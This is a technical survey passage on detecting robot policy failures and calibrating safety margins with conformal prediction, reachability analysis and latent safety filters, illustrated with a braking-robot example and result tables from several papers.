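Density estimates measure how common an input is, without using the model's prediction. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a normalizing flow, a network that learns to turn familiar observations into random noise. For a familiar observation, the resulting vector Z has a probability density proportional to exp(−½|Z|²). An unfamiliar observation tends to give a Z further from zero, so |Z|² can serve as a novelty score. If Z had 100 components, familiar observations would score about 100,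 with a standard deviation of about 14, so a score of 200 would stand out.

### Three hard cases

Ensemble disagreement measures how much the prediction depends on the random starting point of training, so it can be low even where the model lacks the data to predict well. Suppose every cup in the training data was half full. The three networks may all learn that cups of this size tilt by about 2 degrees. For a full cup that will tilt by 12 degrees, they might predict 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, a disagreement of less than 0.1 degrees. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their own five networks. Training each network on a different part of the data can make their errors less alike, but in the cup example no part of the data contains a full cup.

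All three estimates can fail to detect a change in friction. Suppose a robot has learned to brake on a dry floor, where it always stops from 10 m/s within 10 metres. Someone then polishes the floor, and the robot needs 16.7 metres to stop. If the floor looks the same, a density estimate will classify the image as familiar, and the networks' predictions will agree. A Gaussian process will also give low uncertainty, because it has many earlier measurements at the same position and speed.

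Suppose instead that half of the training runs took place on the polished floor. A model that can't distinguish the floors will predict a stopping distance of 13.3 metres with a standard deviation of 3.3 metres, and more runs of the same kind won't reduce that standard deviation. The uncertainty therefore looks aleatoric, but the robot could find out which floor it is on by braking briefly, so whether an uncertainty counts as noise or ignorance depends on what the model can observe.

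An unfamiliar scene can also be harmless. A new tablecloth changes much of the image but not how the arm should grip a cup. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) changed the size and proportions of boxes that two simulated robots had to close. The policy still succeeded with 41% of the unfamiliar boxes. Three detectors that compared the robots' observations with those from earlier successes raised an alarm on every attempt, including the successful ones. The same approach worked well in another task, where unfamiliar observations happened to coincide with failure.

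### Watching a policy for signs of failure

For a robot arm with a learned policy, it is useful to know whether the current attempt will fail. A failure detector computes a score during each attempt, or rollout, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of failed rollouts in which the detector raises an alarm at any point. A false alarm is an alarm during a successful rollout. Engineers usually choose the threshold so that few successful rollouts trigger an alarm.

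STAC, a detector proposed by Agia and colleagues, measures whether a policy keeps changing its plan. The policy plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first part and then plans again. If it plans 16 steps and carries out 8, the old and new plans both cover the next 8 steps. STAC samples many plans each time and measures how much their distribution over the shared steps has changed.

STAC compares distributions of plans rather than single plans because a good policy may pass an obstacle on either side, so two single plans could go in opposite directions by chance. If half of the old plans and half of the new ones go left, the distribution hasn't changed. STAC adds up the changes over the rollout and raises an alarm when the total exceeds that of 95% of successful rollouts.

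In the box-closing simulation, STAC detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successes. Agia and colleagues also tested it on a real robot that pushed a chair. It detected 8 of 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful rollouts. With so few rollouts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

STAC often misses a policy that sticks to a bad plan, such as confidently placing an object in the wrong spot. In simulations where most failures were of this kind, it detected only 44%. Agia and colleagues therefore added a general-purpose vision-language model that judges from video whether the task is progressing. The combination detected 93% but raised the false-alarm rate by 7%. One of the models they used took 14 seconds on average to respond, which may be acceptable for a stalled robot but not for one about to knock something over.

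In a small simulation study of three policies, *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) also found that indecisive movement is a useful sign of failure. Failed attempts contained more reversals of direction than successful ones. Checking for breaches of a speed limit, a common safety measure, predicted failure poorly because a policy can fail while moving smoothly and within its limits.

### Detection without examples of failure

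Xu and colleagues train their density score only on successful rollouts, so nobody has to make the robot fail or predict how it will fail. They tested it and eight other scores on four simulated manipulation tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They used 2,000 rollouts for the simulated tasks and 50 for the real ones.

The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successes without a false alarm. Random guessing gives 50%. With the best score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. A balanced accuracy of 76% could mean that a detector finds 76% of failures with 24% false alarms, or 90% with 38%. These averages somewhat overstate the performance a user can expect, because a user can't know in advance which score will work best in a new setting. The density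 score |Z|² was most often the best.

Unfamiliar conditions caused many false alarms on the real robot. Xu and colleagues tested it with a crumpled towel next to a blue spatula and, in the spill task, with a green towel instead of a white or grey one. Some detectors, with thresholds set in familiar conditions, flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these runs were slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but a robot in an unmodelled situation has no such runs to base them on.

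New tasks can cause the same confusion. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran several detectors, including a version of the density score that also used failed rollouts. In one set of simulated tasks, that version's balanced accuracy was 66% on tasks from its training data and 55% on new ones. On kitchen tasks with a real arm, it fell only from 90% to 84%.

### Detectors inside the policy

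The layers of a VLA policy produce long lists of numbers, called hidden states, as the policy computes an action. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to turn these into a single score for how likely the task is to fail. The network learns from successes and failures on several tasks and is meant to detect failures on others. *SAFE* reports state-of-the-art results for three VLA policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, in simulation and on real robots.

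Other groups have since tested the method. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of it with π0.5, a newer relative of π0, on 600 rollouts of six simulated tasks. Half of the rollouts were failures. With false alarms in 5% of successful rollouts, one version detected 77% of failures by the end of the rollout and the other detected 72%.

Park and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the task. On a real arm that handled cubes, one version of SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 99% on tasks from its training data and 80% on new ones. In kitchen tasks, it had 78% on the training tasks and 88% on new ones. They think the training labels are part of the problem, because if a robot grips a dish correctly and drops it later, the correct grip is labelled a failure too. Their own detector learns mainly from the highest-scoring moment in each rollout,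 and reached 91% on the new cube tasks and 97% on the new kitchen tasks.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested changes to the scene and to the wording of the instruction. A SAFE threshold may then be wrong, because hidden states can shift even when the robot is doing well. SAFECAST uses the same signal, but adds rollouts with irrelevant objects in view or reworded instructions, both for training and for choosing the threshold.

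The two detectors were compared on 2,406 simulated rollouts for each of two policies, and on a real arm with clutter, new objects and changed lighting. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Policy | Alarm on every rollout | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
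| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST scores higher than SAFE in every row. But with π0 on the real arm, both score lower than a detector that raises an alarm on every rollout. That detector scores well because about 58% of the rollouts failed.

The figures in the table are averages over nine thresholds. At the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10%, SAFE scored 0.17 with π0 on the real arm and SAFECAST scored 0.30. If false alarms stayed at 10%, SAFE detected roughly one failure in ten and SAFECAST roughly one in five.

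More variety in the extra rollouts did not reliably help. When Rajaprakash and colleagues varied lighting, table texture and sentence structure instead of using irrelevant objects and simple paraphrases, F1 scores were mostly lower. They also warn that detection may still get worse under changes that the extra rollouts don't cover.

### After the alarm

Bhardwaj and colleagues also compared when SAFE and their own progress probe raised alarms. The probe is a linear formula that uses the hidden states to estimate how much of the task remains. It raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the usual pace, and it needs only successful rollouts for training. The table gives the share of failures detected by each point in the rollout, again with 5% false alarms.

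| Detector | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters | End | Average first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, current step only | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% | 75% through |
| SAFE, with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% | 53% through |
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% | 60% through |

Some alarms come late because the failure itself begins only near the end of a rollout. Other failures may give no warning. When a real arm poured coffee beans into a bowl, the probe and both versions of SAFE did worse than chance at distinguishing failed moments from successful ones, although there were only 20 rollouts. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that beans can spill by chance even when the policy acts normally. If so, a detector could report a spill but not predict it from the policy's behaviour.

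Agia and colleagues state that their method detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. The robot can still pick up a misplaced block after the failure is detected, but detection comes too late if the arm has already pulled too hard on the bag of Skittles.

Computation adds further delay. Xu and colleagues measured about 0.04 seconds per step for their density score and 1.45 seconds for STAC, which needed 256 sampled plans. The braking robot, 12 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, must start braking within 0.2 seconds, but it would travel 14.5 metres in the 1.45 seconds STAC takes.

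Even an early alarm doesn't determine what the robot should do next. *SAFE* mentions stopping, backtracking or asking for help, but its score is a single number that doesn't indicate which of these is safe. If an arm stops halfway through pouring from a jug, the water keeps flowing. A reachability calculation could supply an escape manoeuvre, but it relies on a dynamics model that may be wrong in the situation that set off the alarm.

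## Error bounds calibrated on data

Every dynamics model is somewhat wrong, but engineers can measure its errors in trials and add a margin that covers most of them. Conformal prediction uses these measurements to set a margin that covers the error with a chosen probability. It uses only the model's errors, so it works for a neural network as well as for a formula. This method produced the circles around pedestrians' forecast positions.

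### From 99 stops to a margin

Split conformal prediction, the usual version, keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. For the braking robot, it has five steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the stopping distance.
2. Make 99 more stops and keep them out of the fitting.
3. Give each stop a score, which is the actual stopping distance minus the predicted one.
4. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the margin q.
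5. For a new stop, plan with the predicted distance plus q.

If q is 0.8 metres and the model predicts a stop within 10 metres, the robot plans for a stopping distance of 10.8 metres. At 12 metres from the wall, its safety value falls from 2 metres to 1.2 metres. The margin is one-sided because stopping in less distance than predicted does no harm.

If the new stop takes place under the same conditions as the 99 old ones, it will stay within the longer distance with at least 95% probability. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. In that case at most 94 of the old scores are smaller, so the new score can't exceed q, the 95th smallest old score. Ties can only raise the probability.

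The argument works for any error distribution and any model, although a less accurate model has larger scores and so gets a larger margin. But it needs exchangeability, meaning that the joint probability of the 100 stops is the same in any order. Separate stops on the same floor with the same brakes satisfy this. If the brakes wear out during the trials, later stops tend to be longer, so the new stop, which comes last, has more than a 5% chance of being among the five longest.

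For n trials and an error rate α, the margin is the score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99% coverage, 99 trials give rank 99, so the margin is the largest score. With 98 trials the rank is still 99, but there are only 98 scores, so no finite margin guarantees 99% coverage.

| Coverage | Fewest trials |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
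| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 |

If a designer can tolerate only one long stop in a million, the robot has to make almost a million trial stops, and conditions must not change in the meantime.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is an average over the sets of 99 trials that engineers might have collected. One set may happen to contain few long stops and give too small a margin. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the distribution of the true coverage for a single calibration set. With 99 trials and the 95th smallest score, this distribution is Beta(95, 5), which has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.02.

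The robot's margin therefore has a 44% chance of covering less than 95% of future stops, and a 2.5% chance of covering less than 90%. An engineer who wants to be surer can use a higher score as the margin. With the second-largest of the 99 scores, the chance of covering less than 95% falls to about 4%.

The 95% is also an average over situations. If the robot makes one stop in twenty on a wet patch, the margin could fail at every wet stop and still have 95% coverage overall. Engineers can calibrate a separate margin for wet floors, and 19 wet stops are enough for 95% coverage there. This works only if the robot can detect a wet floor and someone thought to record wet stops.

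The guarantee covers one stop at a time. If a robot makes 200 stops a day, on average about 10 of them will exceed the margin. To cover whole days, engineers can record the largest error on each of 99 days and use the 95th smallest as the margin. All stops on a new day will then stay within the margin with 95% probability, but calibration takes 99 days instead of 99 stops.

### Alarms calibrated on normal runs

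Many failure detectors use the same calculation to set their threshold. For example, the robot completes 99 successful runs, the detector scores how unusual each one looked, and the engineer sets the alarm to go off for any score above the 95th smallest. By the ranking argument, a new successful run has at most a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm.

The argument doesn't apply to failures, because the calibration data contain none. An alarm that ignores the robot and goes off at random in 5% of runs has the same guarantee, but it detects only 5% of failures. At a 10% false alarm rate, SAFE did no better than a random alarm when it monitored the π0 policy on a real arm.

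An engineer with 99 recorded failures could instead set the threshold at the fifth-smallest failure score. The alarm would then detect a new failure with at least 95% probability, if the new failure is exchangeable with the recorded ones. A failure in a situation that nobody has recorded does not meet that condition. For unmodelled hazards, conformal prediction can therefore limit how often the robot stops unnecessarily, but not how often it fails to stop when it should.

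### Checking a learned unsafe set

DeepReach, the network that learns a safety value from the reachability equation, makes errors that nobody can rule out in advance. Lin and Bansal measure them by drawing N random states from the set that the network classifies as safe. They simulate the learned safety policy from each state and count the failures, k. They then choose ε and β so that

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k

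The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if a share ε of the set were unsafe. If this probability is at most β, the unsafe share is at most ε with confidence 1 − β.

They applied this to the nine-dimensional problem in which three vehicles must avoid one another. In one check, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states led to a collision, so with 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the set is safe.

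An earlier version of the method accepted only sets with no failures in the sample, so a few bad states could force engineers to discard a large region. It verified a safe set with a volume of 0.56 at a safety level of 99.999%. By allowing some failures, Lin and Bansal increased the volume to 0.81 at a level of 99.974%. This made the verified set almost half as large again, but raised the permitted share of unsafe states from 1 to 26 in 100,000.

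They also retrained the network on the simulated outcomes, with most of the weight on cases where it had overestimated safety. This made the largest difference for a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones. The original network had no region that reached 99.99% safety, while the retrained one had a region with a volume of 0.19.

The formula comes from scenario optimisation, a branch of engineering in which a designer chooses the best design that works in a random sample of scenarios. The designer may discard the k worst scenarios and then calculates how often the design will fail in new ones. Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction is a special case of scenario optimisation. For the braking robot, if the engineer discards the four worst of the 99 stops, the smallest margin that covers the other 95 is the 95th smallest score, as before. With N = 99, k = 4 and ε = 0.05,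 the left side of the formula is 0.44, the 44% chance of a margin that is too small.

The result applies to states drawn at random from the whole set, so a robot that often operates near the boundary may encounter more errors. The simulations also assume the model is right, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

### Spheres around a robot arm

Reaching between shelves with a robot arm requires knowing how much space the arm will sweep through. Kwon, Michaux and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres*, train a network to predict this space as a set of spheres, one around each joint for each short time interval. Larger tapered shapes between neighbouring spheres enclose the links. If none of these shapes overlaps an obstacle, the planner accepts the movement.

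A predicted sphere may be too small or in the wrong place. Its score is the smallest increase in radius that would make it enclose the true sphere. If the predicted centre is off by 0.5 centimetres and the predicted radius is 0.1 centimetres too large, the score is 0.4 centimetres.

Kwon and colleagues trained the network on 800,000 examples for an arm with seven joints and calibrated it on another 100,000. For 99.9% coverage per sphere, the extra radius ranged from 0.05 centimetres near the base to 0.75 centimetres at the far end of the arm. If the errors are independent, which Kwon and colleagues do not establish, the probability that all eight spheres are large enough is about 0.999⁸, or 99.2%. Without that assumption, adding up the error rates shows that the probability is still at least 1 − 8 × 0.001 = 99.2%.

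This figure applies to one time interval. If a movement had 100 intervals, the permitted errors could add up to 80%, and the guarantee for the whole movement would be only 20%. The true probability would be higher because errors in neighbouring intervals tend to occur together, but the calibration does not measure that tendency.

In simulation, the arm had to reach a goal among randomly placed boxes, with 100 trials for each number of boxes. The table compares the method, CROWS, with SPARROWS and cuRobo. SPARROWS is an earlier planner that calculates the spheres instead of learning them, and cuRobo checks for collisions only at separate moments along the path.

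| Planner | 10 boxes | 20 boxes | 40 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWS | 87 successes, no collisions | 58 successes, no collisions | 37 successes, no collisions |
| SPARROWS | 87 successes, no collisions | 62 successes, no collisions | 40 successes, no collisions |
| cuRobo | 59 successes, 41 collisions | 45 successes, 55 collisions | 22 successes, 78 collisions |

CROWS and SPARROWS failed by stopping when they could not find a safe plan. With 40 boxes, the learned spheres cut planning time from 0.24 to 0.21 seconds per step. Kwon and colleagues did not test the network without the extra radius, so the results don't show how many collisions the radius prevented. On a real arm, CROWS also reached its goals without a collision.

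The margin covers errors in the predicted shape of the arm's movement. The planner treats obstacle positions as exact and assumes that obstacles stay still, so the guarantee does not cover a cup that someone has just put down or one that the camera has missed.

### Reachable sets without a known model

Engineers who have no reliable equations for a robot can learn a model from recorded runs and use conformal prediction to bound the model's errors. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) predict the robot's state for each of the next K steps and draw a region around each prediction. If none of these regions touches the failure set, the starting state passes the safety check.

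The error bound has to hold for all K steps together. Ma and colleagues try two ways to achieve this. One divides the permitted error rate among the steps. The other multiplies each step's error by a weight and uses the largest weighted error as the run's score. The weights are chosen on separate data and keep one difficult step from enlarging the regions at all the others. The two methods gave nearly the same result in most of the experiments.

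They used 1,000 runs for calibration with an error rate of α = 0.1, and then tested N = 2,000 new starting states. If a share v of these pass, their theorem gives

P(safe for K steps) ≥ (v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ)

The square-root term allows for chance in the selection of the 2,000 starting states, and δ, here 0.05, is the probability that this allowance is too small. Even if every state passes, the bound is (1 − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.83, so the method cannot certify more than about 83% safety with these settings.

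The theorem also assumes that the 90% coverage holds from every starting state, but split conformal prediction guarantees it only on average. Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α fixes this, because at most a share α of all runs can leave their regions. The change makes little difference when nearly all states pass. For example, 0.97 − 0.1 is 0.87, while 0.97 × 0.9 is 0.873.

Ma and colleagues train the policy together with the error bounds, so that the regions stay small and clear of failures. They compared the result with five other learning methods in seven simulated settings, including drones, lane following and a robot with 72 state dimensions. In a task where a cart had to balance a pole, none of the other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second), while the new policy was verified with high probability for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds). Two other methods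 matched its guarantees for drones, but only because their drones had learned to barely move.

In simulation, the policy also rarely broke its safety constraints over much longer runs, but the guarantee does not cover this result. The method assumes that the robot can observe its full state, which an arm in a cluttered kitchen cannot do.

### Covering most cases and covering every place

A set can contain 99.9% of a robot's possible end positions while the remaining 0.1% lie far outside it. If the braking robot stops within 11 metres in 999 cases out of 1,000 and slides for 20 metres in the other, a bound of 11 metres has 99.9% coverage. A person standing 15 metres away is outside the bound, but the robot can still reach them.

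In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) ask how many simulated runs engineers need to find the reachable set itself, all the places where the robot can end up. They measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point in either the estimated or the true set to the nearest point in the other. In the braking example, if the estimated set ends at 11 metres and the true one at 20, the error is 9 metres.

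For this stricter goal, the number of samples grows roughly as

(e^(LT) R / r)ⁿ

Here n is the number of state dimensions, R is the size of the set of starting states, r is the permitted error, T is the length of the run, and L is an upper bound on how fast neighbouring paths can separate. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of samples by 2ⁿ, which is 8 for a car with three state dimensions and 4,096 for a quadrotor with twelve.

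Liu and colleagues prove that no method based on independent random samples can avoid this growth in the worst case. For a permitted error of a tenth of R, a 5% chance of exceeding it and an LT of 1, their lower bound is about 2,900 samples in three dimensions and 46 trillion in twelve. The 99 trials for the braking robot's margin would be enough in any number of dimensions, because conformal prediction gives no guarantee about where the uncovered 1% or 5% will end up.

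They also simulated robot arms with two, three and four links, whose states have four, six and eight dimensions. The table shows how many times more samples they needed to halve the error, calculated from the trends they measured. For the last column, the program searched for informative starting states instead of choosing them at random.

| Links | Random sampling | Targeted sampling |
|---|---|---|
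| 2 | 12 times | 7 times |
| 3 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 4 | 65 times | 23 times |

Targeted sampling helps, but the computation required still rises steeply with each added link. The proof covers the worst case over a broad class of systems whose motion follows fixed equations. A real robot may have structure that makes its reachable set easier to find, and Liu and colleagues suggest using physical laws such as conservation of energy.

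### A filter that changes its own data

A safety filter's interventions can break exchangeability. Tabbara and colleagues calibrated the learned safety value for a simulated car that had to overtake a slower vehicle while another came towards it. They took one state from each of 10,000 runs, which avoids the dependence between successive states in the same run. In each state, they compared the network's safety value with the value the car achieved when it followed the learned safety policy. They subtracted a margin based on these comparisons from the network's output, so that the filter intervened earlier.

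Five networks, trained identically except for their random starting point, were each tested in 50 runs at an error rate of 6%. Without a filter, the car collided or left the road in 46% of runs.

| Network | Calibrated margin | Runs with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |

The networks with the largest margins had the most failures. Tabbara and colleagues explain that the safety policy was trained mainly in states where the car was about to get into danger. A large margin makes the filter take over much earlier, in states that were rare in the policy's training, where it may act unsafely. Another explanation is that a poorly trained network needs a large margin and also has a poor safety policy. The experiment can't distinguish the two. With 50 runs, the difference between 2% and 4% is also a single failure.

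To fix this, they calibrate again after the filter is finished. They run the complete system from new random starting states and count the runs that end in failure. These runs include the filter's effect on the data, so the result applies to future runs from the same distribution of starting states. For example, a filter that combined the five networks failed in 2 of 50 runs. By Lin and Bansal's formula, its true failure rate is at most about 12%, with 95% confidence.

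### When the road ices over

A calibrated bound can also fail because the environment changes. The braking robot's bound of 10.8 metres was calculated correctly for the floor where the 99 trials took place. On ice, the robot needs 50 metres to stop from 10 m/s, so every stop from that speed exceeds the bound and coverage drops from 95% to zero.

The organisers of a 2025 workshop on uncertainty at the robotics conference RSS listed such changes among their open questions. They also asked whether formal assurances of this kind matter in practice, for instance to companies that build robots.

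Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the margin as errors occur. The designer sets a target error rate α and a step size λ. The method keeps a working rate αₜ, which determines the margin at time t, and updates it after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the outcome exceeded the bound (a miss) and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the working rate, so fewer of the past errors may exceed the margin, and the margin for the next step increases.

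With a target of 0.05 and a step of 0.1, one miss takes the working rate from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.1 × (0.05 − 1) = −0.045. No finite margin has a negative error rate, so the method sets the margin to infinity. The robot must then use its most cautious fallback, such as crawling. Each later outcome within the bound adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the working rate. The table shows the sequence from the robot's 99 calibration stops through one miss.

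| Moment | Working rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Before the miss | 0.050 | fifth-largest past error |
| After the miss | −0.045 | infinite |
| 9 outcomes later | 0.000 | infinite |
| 11 outcomes later | 0.010 | largest past error |
| 13 outcomes later | 0.020 | second-largest past error |
| 19 outcomes later | 0.050 | sixth-largest past error |

It takes 19 good outcomes to make up for one miss, which is why the long-run error rate comes to one in twenty. This holds without exchangeability. In the form that Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, present it, the average error over T steps differs from the target by at most

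(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (λT)

where α₁ is the initial working rate. For the braking robot, this is 10.5/T. The actual limit is a little lower, because the robot can't have another miss while the margin is infinite. It can have at most 6 misses in the first 100 steps and 51 in the first 1,000. Several misses can still come one after another. After 94 good outcomes, for example, the working rate has risen to 0.52, which leaves room for six misses in a row.

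The ice example also shows that the method can reduce the margin too soon. The miss produced an error of 40 metres, the difference between the predicted 10 metres and the actual 50. Eleven outcomes later, the margin is 40 metres, which is enough for ice. After two more outcomes, it falls to the second-largest error, which was recorded on the dry floor and may be only a metre or two. If the road is still icy and the robot drives at full speed again, there will be another miss.

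### Adaptive Conformal Filtering

Huriot and colleagues apply this update to a latent safety filter, which computes the safety value from a world model's compressed description of camera images. Their method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering, changes its threshold while the robot is running, whereas UNISafe, another latent filter, calibrates a threshold before deployment.

Before each step, the learned function Q predicts the safety value that will result from an action. After the step, the robot calculates an updated value R from its new image. The score is max{Q − R, 0}, the amount by which the robot overestimated its safety. The filter computes a margin q from past scores at the current working rate. Ignoring a correction for discounting, the task policy may act only if the predicted value of its action exceeds q plus a small threshold ε. Otherwise the learned safety policy takes over.

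For example, if the margin is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, an action needs a predicted value of about 0.6. After a series of overestimates, the same action might need 1.5. When the working rate falls so low that the margin becomes infinite, the safety policy takes over regardless of the prediction.

Huriot and colleagues prove that the next safety value stays above its precomputed lower bound in at least a fraction 1 − α of all steps, apart from an error that shrinks as 1/T. In the long run, the task policy's actions therefore take the learned value below ε in at most a fraction α of all steps. They also claim that this limit holds among only the steps in which the task policy acts, but this stronger claim does not follow from their theorem. For example, if α is 0.2 and the task policy acts in half of all steps, the bound could fail in 20% of all steps, all of them steps in which the task policy acts,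 giving a failure rate of 40% among those steps.

Both experiments were simulated. In the first, a car seen from above had to get past two obstacles to reach a goal, using a task policy that ignored them. Huriot and colleagues trained the filter at constant speed and then varied the speed or steering at random. They compared their filter with one that had the same ε but no adaptive margin. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 605 steps each.

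| Conditions | Steps below ε, fixed | Steps below ε, adaptive | Safety policy active, fixed | Safety policy active, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 steps | 22.3 steps |
| Random speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 steps | 22.2 steps |
| Random steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 steps | 25.7 steps |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 steps | 25.7 steps |

The car reached its goal five times in every run with either filter. The adaptive filter intervened more often in all four conditions, so some of its advantage may come from greater caution rather than from adapting. A fixed filter with a higher threshold would have been a useful comparison. The target error rate was 0.2, which allows about 120 misses in 605 steps, so the theorem guarantees much less than the car achieved.

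The second task is better evidence for adaptation. A simulated car had to drive to a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles, in 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. Here a step counts as unsafe if the learned value is negative.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Safety policy active | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | none | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 steps | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 steps | 0.96 |
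| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36 | 424 steps | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 steps | 0.80 |

With α = 0.2, the adaptive filter intervened slightly less often than the fixed one but had only a quarter as many unsafe steps, so it must have intervened at better moments. With either filter, however, the car reached only about a fifth as many goals as it did without one, and a robot that completes so few tasks may not be worth running.

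In both tables, an unsafe step is one where the learned safety value was too low, not a collision. The method measures its errors by comparing the same network's outputs before and after a step. If the network can't detect the ice, it may overestimate the safety value by the same amount both times, which would make the score zero.

### When one error is enough

A guarantee on the long-run error rate limits the share of errors, but not their size or timing. Such a guarantee suits weather forecasting, where a wrong forecast one day does not prevent a better one the next. A robot that broke someone's arm one day and operated safely for the next 19 could still satisfy the guarantee, though the safe days would not make up for the injury.

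Huriot and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is soft, but they give several reasons why an error need not lead to failure. The learned value is only an estimate, so the safety policy may still be able to avoid failure when that value is negative. The threshold ε provides a margin, so a small overestimate need not take the robot into the unsafe set. Early errors also make the filter more cautious, and the robot can keep the adjusted threshold for later tasks with the same source of error.

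These replies are convincing when errors start small. If a drone's motors wear out over several weeks, its predictions will be slightly wrong many times before the drone is in danger, so the margin can grow in time. The replies are much weaker when the change is sudden. When the braking robot meets ice for the first time and starts to brake 10.8 metres from the wall, it hits the wall at almost 9 m/s, and the working rate falls to −0.045 only then. A light test of the brakes 60 metres from the wall would have revealed the same error while the robot still had room to stop.

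## Filters for failures that can be seen but not written down

The braking robot's margin is its distance to the wall, which an engineer can calculate. Nobody has a comparable formula for how close an open bag of Skittles is to spilling. It would have to account for the position of every sweet, the friction between the sweets and the folds in the bag, and a camera outside the bag can measure very little of this. Yet anyone who looks at a photograph of the table can tell whether sweets have spilled.

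A latent safety filter learns its margin from such judgements. Nakamura and colleagues, who proposed the method, compute reachability inside a world model.

### From labelled images to a safety value

Engineers build and run the filter in five steps:

1. Record images and actions while the robot handles the objects, both well and badly, and train a world model on the recordings. Its encoder turns an image into a latent state z, and its transition model predicts the next z from the current one and an action.
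2. Label the images that show a failure, such as sweets on the table.
3. Train a classifier l(z) to give negative numbers for failures and positive numbers for everything else. This is the margin function.
4. Solve the discounted recursion for the safety value V, with the world model in place of the dynamics f.
5. While the robot runs, predict the next latent state under the proposed action, and let the safety policy take over unless V is above a threshold there.

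In the third step, each safe image adds max{0, δ − l(z)} to the training loss, and each image of a failure adds max{0, δ + l(z)}. With δ = 1, a safe image with an output of 0.4 adds 0.6, and one with an output above 1 adds nothing. The loss therefore does not train the classifier to give a higher output to a bag that is further from spilling. V is in arbitrary units instead of metres, so the threshold is a matter of judgement. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 for a simulated arm and 0.3 for a real one.

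A grid is infeasible for the fourth step because the latent state has 544 dimensions even for a simple simulated car. Nakamura and colleagues use reinforcement learning, with the world model as the simulator. In a process called imagination, the program encodes a random recorded image, tries actions and uses the transition model to predict what follows. In the car experiment, each imagined run ended after 25 steps, before the predictions could drift too far from the recordings.

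This training causes no further spills, and nobody has to demonstrate how to rescue a tilting bag. People label only visible failures, and the recursion computes which earlier states lead to them. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

### A car, three blocks and a bag of sweets

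The simulated car from the earlier reachability example, which must avoid a round obstacle, shows how much is lost by using images instead of exact states. The latent filter received a small image and the car's heading, and learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving. A second filter, trained with the same program, had the car's exact position and dynamics.

Nakamura and colleagues started the car in 250 states from which an exact solution could avoid the obstacle. The latent filter's safety policy avoided it in 240 of those runs, and the policy of the filter with full information did so in 246. Over the whole state space, the latent filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The image was nearly as good as the exact state here, but the obstacle was in plain view and the recordings covered every action the car could take.

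In the block task, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, a rule that cannot be written as a minimum distance. The comparison method, SQRL, used the same world model and classifier to estimate the risk of failure and intervened when it exceeded a threshold. Each method ran 50 times.

| Filter | Safe lift | Block toppled | Unfinished |
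|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
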